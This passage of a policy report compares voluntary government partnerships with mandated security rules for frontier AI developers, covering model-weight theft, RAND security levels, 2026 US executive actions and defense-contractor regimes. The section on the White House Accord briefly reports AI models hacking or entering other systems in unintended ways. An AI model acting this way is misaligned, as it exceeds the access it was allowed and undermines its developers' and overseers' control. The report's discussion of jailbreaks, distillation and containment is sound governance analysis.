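# Voluntary public-private security partnerships as an alternative to mandated security rules for frontier AI developers

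## What is a voluntary security partnership, and what would replace it?

In a voluntary security partnership, a company accepts security help or duties from a government but may lawfully refuse them or leave. In artificial intelligence, these companies are frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build models at or near the highest capability available. Foreign intelligence services want what these companies hold, and a government can try to protect it by offering advice, testing, money or legal protection to companies that cooperate. It can also impose a mandated regime, which is a set of security rules binding by law or contract, with checks and penalties.

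US policy in 2026 leaned toward voluntary cooperation. In a June memorandum, the president told national security agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. An executive order that month outlined a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Critics had already called for more. Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that light-touch policy leaves the country's most advanced AI research open to theft and sabotage.

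### What an attacker could take

The most valuable single object is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit US research institute RAND, focuses on weights because they condense everything that goes into training, including computing power. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate RAND used at the time, running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere, because the file runs to terabytes and most work with a model does not require reading all of it.

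Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of their value: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model. An insight doesn't run by itself, but a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to every later model. Insights also leak more easily than weights because they sit in code, documents, slides and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation.

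Developers also hold unreleased models. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney argue that the theft of these models is the real risk to US interests, and that companies cannot secure them alone. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* also warns of sabotage, which could leave a model untrustworthy.

A rival can copy a model's abilities without a break-in by using distillation, which means collecting the model's answers to large numbers of queries and training its own model on them. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of such efforts from China in September 2026. The agencies accused six China-based firms of targeting the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok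 models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Stronger security for the model's weights would do little to prevent distillation, because the attacker can use the ordinary customer interface.

### Why states are harder to stop than criminals

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can commit, in a scheme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. A crime syndicate can put about ten experienced professionals on a target for several months, with up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state uses about 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million, and the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. For its highest priorities, such a state can commit 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion.

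Besides having more money, states can intercept communications and give their operatives legal cover. They also build tools once and reuse them, so each additional break-in costs them far less than the tools did. RAND listed 38 ways to reach the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and rated eight as likely infeasible for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states. RAND thought it was more likely to have understated the threat than overstated it. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

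Developers have responded by hiring from US intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It is less clear whether the agencies are ready to help. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

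### The five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match each class of attacker with the protection likely to stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff log in with more than a password (multifactor authentication) |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops or other local devices |
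| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection |

The SL4 limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. If the hardware lets one megabyte per second out of the store, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to leave. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some held that SL3 measures would suffice against anyone,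 while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top state. The levels are therefore a rough guide, and RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would take help from the national security community. This complicates the choice between partnership and mandate, because a company legally required to reach SL5 would still need the government's help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a voluntary standard for that level.

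The leading developers appear to be well short of it. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a retelling of that report, places both companies "at or just below" SL3. Another retelling, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta), places them below SL3. If either account is right, a capable state could probably break in.

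### From advice to statute

Under pure self-regulation, a developer writes its own security policy and checks its own compliance, and the only outside pressure comes from its customers and the risk to its reputation. Several developers have published such policies. Other arrangements give outsiders a larger role but stop short of a statute. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, outlines detailed designs for the arrangements in the last three rows below. The other rows describe the usual form of each arrangement, though particular agreements can differ.

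| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who checks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government advice | Any company | Nobody | Nothing |
| Joint technical standards | Any company | Nobody, until a contract or law adopts the standard | Nothing by itself |
| Testing agreement | Any company, before signing and often afterward | Government testers, within the agreed scope | The company learns of the weakness and decides what to do |
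| Cost-sharing | Any company willing to forgo the money | The funding agency | Loss of funds |
| Industry certification | Any company, but members accept the rules | Independent auditors and an industry committee | A repair plan, then suspension, loss of the certificate and public disclosure |
| Procurement conditions | Any company willing to forgo government sales | Accredited assessors and a government office | A repair plan, then suspension or loss of authorization to sell |
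| Statute | No company within the law's scope | A regulator, through audits, inspections and test attacks | A repair plan, then fines, limits on operations and public disclosure |

Some of these already have counterparts in AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on AI standards with industry, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers. Some people also advocate public support for hardening, meaning changes to systems, buildings and staff procedures that make them harder to attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, the highest on the scale.

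Mitch and colleagues call industry certification and procurement conditions "voluntary but binding" because a company may stay out, but must accept audits and sanctions if it joins. How free that choice is depends on what the company would lose by refusing. A firm can decline the US rules for handling classified information if it can do without classified contracts. A nuclear plant cannot operate without a license, so its owner has no such option. Procurement conditions are voluntary for a developer with plenty of private customers, but close to compulsory for one that depends on the government.

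Punishment is rare even under compulsory rules. Mitch and colleagues found that existing US regimes mostly reserve penalties for serious, repeated or willful violations, and usually begin by giving the offender a chance to fix the problem. Regulation that starts with persuasion and escalates only when a company does not cooperate is called responsive regulation. An adviser and a regulator may therefore start by telling a company much the same thing, but only the regulator can move on to fines if the company does nothing.

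### RAND's comparison of four approaches

Mitch and colleagues wanted to know which of these arrangements would best secure frontier AI. They studied existing US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards (they count seven regimes but list eight). They also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. From this they drew up three hypothetical compliance regimes and a looser fourth option.

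Under the first approach, Congress would pass a law giving a Commerce Department body power over developers. The law would sort developers by the computing power they use in training, with the strictest duties for models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to report significant security incidents within 72 hours. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. The second approach would bind only developers whose models federal agencies use, and would scale their duties to the sensitivity of the data. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify its members. The fourth would rely on self-regulation, with government help on standards, threat intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

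| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Minimizes industry burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low (heavy burden) |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High (light burden) |
| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | High (light burden) |

These ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements. They depend mainly on how many developers each approach would cover and how much power is behind it. The statutory design has the top rating for security, "high", but would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, short of SL5. Only the federal-use design reaches SL5, and only for models that handle secret and top-secret data.

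The "low" for voluntary collaboration reflects uneven uptake, because security would improve only in certain areas and only at companies that work with the government. But frontier AI has few developers, and if all of them joined and stayed, much of that objection would no longer apply, although the government still could not compel a reluctant member to act. Mandatory rules might also disappoint, according to Mitch and colleagues, because officials may lack the expertise to keep them current and companies that feel no ownership of them may do the minimum needed to pass an inspection.

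Their case studies support part of this worry. US law has long required health-care organizations to protect patient records, yet when the health department began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread noncompliance. The department's investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. Private rules depend on inspection as much as public ones do, and industry checks have failed too. In the payment-card scheme, some scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates anyway.

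The study's most serious limit is that little public information exists on how secure organizations became under the regimes it examined. Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which approach yields the strongest security. They also spoke with relatively few current employees of AI developers, some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and the cases were mainly American. They therefore make their advice conditional on the level of risk. Mandates may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophe, while lighter arrangements may be enough if the risks are more moderate.

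### Accountability and cost

Such a choice leaves open two practical questions about voluntary partnerships. The first is who is accountable when a company falls short. A statute names a regulator and sets out its powers, but the parties to a voluntary arrangement may keep even its terms secret. The government did not publish the US framework of 2026, and only the participating companies know the details, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a participant promised or whether it has kept those promises.

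The second question is whether developers will keep participating as costs rise. Joining is easy when it involves only threat briefings and better passwords. RAND found that cost and effort increase significantly from one security level to the next, and that SL5 would require developers to rethink how they build data centers and sharply restrict access to model weights. A developer that adopts these measures may fall behind a rival that refuses to, and a voluntary partnership allows that refusal.

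## What have governments and AI developers agreed so far, and how voluntary is it?

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have made a series of agreements with the US and UK governments. The published agreements deal mostly with testing and controlling models, to limit the harm a model does once people use it. Fewer of the terms commit developers to protecting their weights, insights and unreleased models from intruders and disloyal staff, so a developer could honor almost all of the agreements and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

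| Arrangement | What developers do | What they get in return | Who takes part | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Make general promises on safety and security | Nothing specific | Google, Meta, OpenAI and others, then eight more companies | No legal penalty |
| CAISI agreements (from 2024) | Let US government testers examine models before release | Test results and advice | Anthropic and OpenAI, later many other leading developers | No legal penalty |
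| UK AI Security Institute testing | Let UK government testers examine models and safeguards | Test results and advice | Anthropic, among others | No legal penalty |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 (August 2026) | Give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities | A ruling on whether the model is covered, and a say in who gets it early | Unpublished | Unpublished |
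| White House Accord (September 2026) | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Regular meetings on standards | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | No legal penalty |

### Early promises and government testing

The Biden administration negotiated the first promises in July 2023 with Google, Meta, OpenAI and several other companies. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. In these nonbinding commitments, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The text did not set a required security level or name an inspector, and companies kept their promises unevenly.

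In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement that lets the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the department later renamed CAISI, test models before their release. The testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but the agreements don't let them block a release. Many of the other leading labs made their models available for testing in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

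The think tank sees this testing as a reason not to create a licensing system. It cites a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then identify threats and coordinate a response without new legislation. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on each developer to recognize and admit that a capability is new.

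The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Before launching its Fable 5 model in 2026, Anthropic worked with the institute, the US government and private testers to attack the model's safeguards. This testing took thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that works across a wide range of tasks. Despite this cooperation, the US government restricted Fable 5 soon after its launch.

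### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the policy, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the announcement started the process that led to the president's order of June 2.

The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), aims, among other things, to protect American intellectual property from theft. Its operative sections contain no duty, funding or technical help meant specifically to protect developers' weights. The closest provision is a clearinghouse, also voluntary, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to find and patch software flaws.

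Section 3 of the order, on testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework around it.

The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers this choice significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI.

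RAND's hypothetical statute, by contrast, sorted models by the computing power used to train them. A developer knows that figure before training starts. But a small amount of further training can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold, as an article in Tech Policy Press points out. Repeating a capability test can catch the change. The drawback of this particular test is that its criteria are classified. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them.

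Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so this period may end well before the public launch. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, which the order leaves the agencies and developers to work out.

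Trusted partners are organizations that receive a covered model early. The developer and the government choose them together, and the stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An electricity company, for instance, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems before criminals had the same tool. Early access also has commercial value, and Ropes & Gray warns that it may give certain companies a privileged position.

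Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An essay in the online law journal Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it cites no statute that would support one. The essay predicts that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose it.

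But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3. It does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and under a later clause the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The disclaimer would therefore give little help to a developer facing compulsion under a different law.

### The framework of August 2026

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies finished the framework by its deadline in early August. The framework provides for voluntary tests of a model's offensive cyber abilities before wide release. The government did not publish the text. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter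 to Britain, whose AI Security Institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer is free to provide it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework relies on developers' cooperation, and a lobbyist quoted by Axios said it was never the right tool for advanced open models from China. The framework may therefore delay an American model while doing nothing about a similar Chinese one. Developers have to weigh that risk against whatever they gain by taking part, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes lingering questions about that tradeoff.

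### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

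The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and use, and watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

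The first layer also includes keeping models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents. These controls are meant to contain the model, though some measures, such as a strict limit on the data that can leave a network, would also help protect it from theft. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires anyone to test whether an intruder could copy the weights.

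The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Both sides had political reasons to sign. The ceremony took place five weeks before the midterm elections. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that AI executives and investors had been among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with the president.

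The accord set no dates. In October the president formed a task force to work on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group adopted its charter later that month, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 its members met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

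| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

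These dates let outsiders ask whether a company has hired its auditor on time, but the audit itself will be harder to judge. The pledges remain voluntary, Stan notes, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, and the standards due in January are internal. The companies also only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Missing a date would break no rule, though it may embarrass the company and the White House.

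### What happened when Anthropic refused a request

Well before the framework and the accord existed, the government had shown that it could act against a developer that refused its request. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order with its disclaimer, the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

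Its directive covered two models with the same underlying capabilities. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, called a deemed export. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it had to switch off both models for everyone.

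The two sides disagreed about the danger. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the evidence it had received was verbal. The technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including older and rival ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. That evidence comes from the company whose product was at stake, but it is specific enough for others to check.

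One official gave Axios a different reason, which Transformer also cites. The official said Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could have done little to meet that condition, however good its safeguards were.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer required a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

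Fable 5 came back with an improved classifier, a program that detects and blocks particular uses. Anthropic had worked with the government to train it to stop the reported technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the new safeguards as US-approved. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 now blocked basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks.

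Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, Bove reported. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The executive order asks developers to give the government early access voluntarily. Anthropic had strong reasons to make its promise, because a ban was ending and another could disrupt its planned stock market listing, but nothing public shows that the government demanded the promise as a condition.

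On June 26, during the ban, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) both describe the partners as vetted. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, adds that OpenAI acted under pressure.

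### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. It also argues that the treatment of Anthropic serves as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner wrote both this analysis and the article on the framework's open questions, but others have reached the same conclusion. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the June directive "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it came after the launch and followed no agreed test or threshold.

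The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, wrote that the ban may have been a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

The administration's case for voluntary cooperation is based on speed and innovation. According to the executive order, the United States leads in AI because its industry is talented and the country refuses to burden it with regulation. The order presents working closely with companies as the way to put the best and most secure technology into use quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places the order in a series of measures against onerous rules. At the accord's signing, the vice president again expressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and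 industry accord*.

Taking the voluntary route, the agencies completed a testing framework in about two months, without waiting for Congress. Lutnick said of the June dispute that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. On that view, the controls were a temporary response to a specific danger, and the government lifted them once the company had dealt with it.

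Some opponents of licensing share the critics' concern about abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, will become a political tool for whoever is in office. The Center for American Progress fears much the same from a system with no public rules, where an administration could, for example, secretly grant early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. The James Madison Institute would keep testing voluntary, while the Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

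*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), published three days after the order, also favors a statute. It praised the order's structure but faulted it for not being mandatory. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. By late June, some others in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026). Companies need to know the rules in advance to plan around them, and they can't if a new rule may arrive by letter without warning.

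No published rule requires every developer to seek permission before release, as a licensing law would, so "licensing" overstates the evidence in that respect. Fable 5 went on sale without a license. The restrictions affected two companies within one month, and OpenAI's statement shows that the government made a request, but not what would have followed a refusal.

The Anthropic case is harder to describe as voluntary. The company used its right to refuse, and the government then got much the same result by legal order. Political scientists call the credible prospect of such compulsion the "shadow of hierarchy", and it now accompanies any request about the release of a powerful model. A developer may lawfully stay out of the August framework, but it can't assume it will then be free to release what it likes.

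That pressure has so far been about who may use a model. According to accounts of the June dispute, the government asked for stronger safeguards against misuse and for early access, but there are no reports that it demanded Anthropic or OpenAI guard their weights better. An export ban would also be a clumsy way to make such a demand, because cutting off customers' access leaves the weights on the same servers with the same defenses. Developers remain much freer to refuse requests to protect their weights against theft.

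## How do the compulsory rules for defense contractors differ?

Companies that work for the US military must protect the sensitive information they handle, and the government can check their security and punish failures. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) covers classified information. DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, covers sensitive but unclassified information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) is meant to check whether contractors have the required defenses.

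Like other procurement conditions, these duties come with a contract, so a frontier AI developer can avoid them by declining the work. They differ from a voluntary partnership mainly in that they are binding once a company accepts.

### Classified work

A company that wants to handle classified information needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that the work requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the program for the Pentagon and many other agencies, then reviews the company's ownership and management. The company signs a security agreement, and its top executive and the managers responsible for security must obtain personal clearances. If DCSA approves, it grants a facility clearance, which makes the company as a whole eligible for access to classified information.

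Foreign ownership can delay this. The company must disclose its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and DCSA decides whether a foreign party could influence how it handles secrets. For a minority investor with no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to accept government-approved US citizens on the board, or transfer its voting rights to them. A developer with large foreign investors might therefore have to change how it is governed, which goes well beyond anything in the published AI agreements.

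Once cleared, the company must report changes in ownership, suspicious contacts, doubts about cleared employees and any loss of classified material. It must also run an insider threat program and inspect itself every year. DCSA conducts its own reviews and tells the company what to fix. After serious failures, DCSA can invalidate the clearance, which blocks new classified contracts, and eventually revoke it.

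These rules protect the government's secrets. The weights a developer trains for its commercial products are not ordinarily classified, even if a foreign government would like to have them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the president's June memorandum. A copy of a model on such a network has the protection of a classified system, but the developer's other copies of the same weights do not, so a thief would have reason to target those instead.

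### Sensitive but unclassified work

Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings of a weapon part, is not secret, but a law or government policy requires that it be safeguarded. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold CUI to meet 110 security requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The requirements come from NIST publication SP 800-171 and include restricting who can use a system, recording what users do and encrypting sensitive files.

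A company takes on these duties when it accepts a contract with the DFARS clause and handles information the clause covers. It must identify the systems that hold that information, apply the NIST requirements to them, and pass the clause on to any subcontractor that will also handle the information. It must report any cyber incident affecting those systems or that information to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. After an incident, it must also preserve images of the affected machines for 90 days, hand over any malicious software it isolates, and give investigators access if they ask.

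The clause has the same limitation for AI as the classified rules. As GAO notes, CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not receive from the government or create for it. A developer could therefore comply fully with the clause and still leave its most valuable weights on poorly defended servers.

### What happened when nobody checked

For several years the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they met the 110 requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors' networks and found that the contractors did not consistently implement the rules. Some gaps were basic, such as weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication. The inspector general also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding it a contract.

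According to GAO, the Pentagon started CMMC in response to the audit's findings, to confirm that companies were meeting existing requirements. In the defense act for fiscal year 2020, Congress had also ordered a consistent framework for contractor cybersecurity. For most contractors, CMMC therefore added a check on compliance but very few new requirements.

False assurances have also come to light through lawsuits. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. A contractor that bills the Pentagon while misrepresenting its cybersecurity may be liable even if it is never hacked.

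A contractor's assessment of its own compliance can be very wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon for its compliance with the NIST requirements, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the score at -142. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. In another 2025 settlement, Raytheon, its parent RTX and a firm called Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had used a noncompliant internal system on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts.

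*AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady run of such settlements through 2025, many with companies that had accepted security terms without investing enough to understand and meet them. But these were only a handful of cases among tens of thousands of contractors that handle sensitive information, and they came to light years after the events. The law also punishes misrepresentation rather than weak security, so a contractor that honestly reports a terrible score has made no false claim, though it may lose the contract.

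This kind of liability has no close equivalent in an unpaid partnership, because a developer that overstates its security to the government has usually made no claim for payment to which the act could apply.

### How CMMC works

CMMC sorts contracts by the sensitivity of the information involved. The table follows GAO's description of the program as the Pentagon designed it, before the 2026 suspension.

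| Level | Information involved | Requirements | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a contract | 15 | By the company, every year |
| 2, less sensitive contracts | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | By the company, every three years |
| 2, more sensitive contracts | Defense-related CUI | 110 | By an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | By Pentagon assessors, every three years |

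The office that needs the product or service chooses the required level, and a contracting officer writes it into the invitation to bid. A company must have the right status by the time the Pentagon awards the contract, and must then affirm every year that it still complies. A false affirmation exposes it to liability under the False Claims Act, even if nobody inspects the company.

The Pentagon estimated that assessments would cost from $4,042, for a larger company assessing itself at Level 1, to $117,768, for a larger company hiring an outside firm at Level 2. It estimated that the outside assessment would cost a small company about $104,670. These figures exclude the cost of the defenses themselves because the Pentagon reasoned that contractors were already required to have them.

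Level 3 is different because its 24 extra requirements are new. They are meant to protect critical information from advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced and patient hackers who often work for states. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that meeting them would cost a small company about $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year afterward, and a larger company about $21.1 million and then $4.1 million a year. These estimates are a better guide than the assessment fees to what a serious defense against states might cost, though Level 3 was not designed for AI weights and a large AI developer would have far more to protect.

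The program took years to put in place. Contractors objected to the first version's complexity and cost, and the Pentagon announced a simpler one in November 2021. The rule establishing it took effect in December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025), and another rule began adding CMMC requirements to contracts on November 10, 2025. In the first year, most companies only had to assess themselves. Outside assessments would begin in November 2026 and Pentagon-led ones a year later, and the program would cover all applicable contracts from November 2028.

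### Why the Pentagon suspended the outside checks

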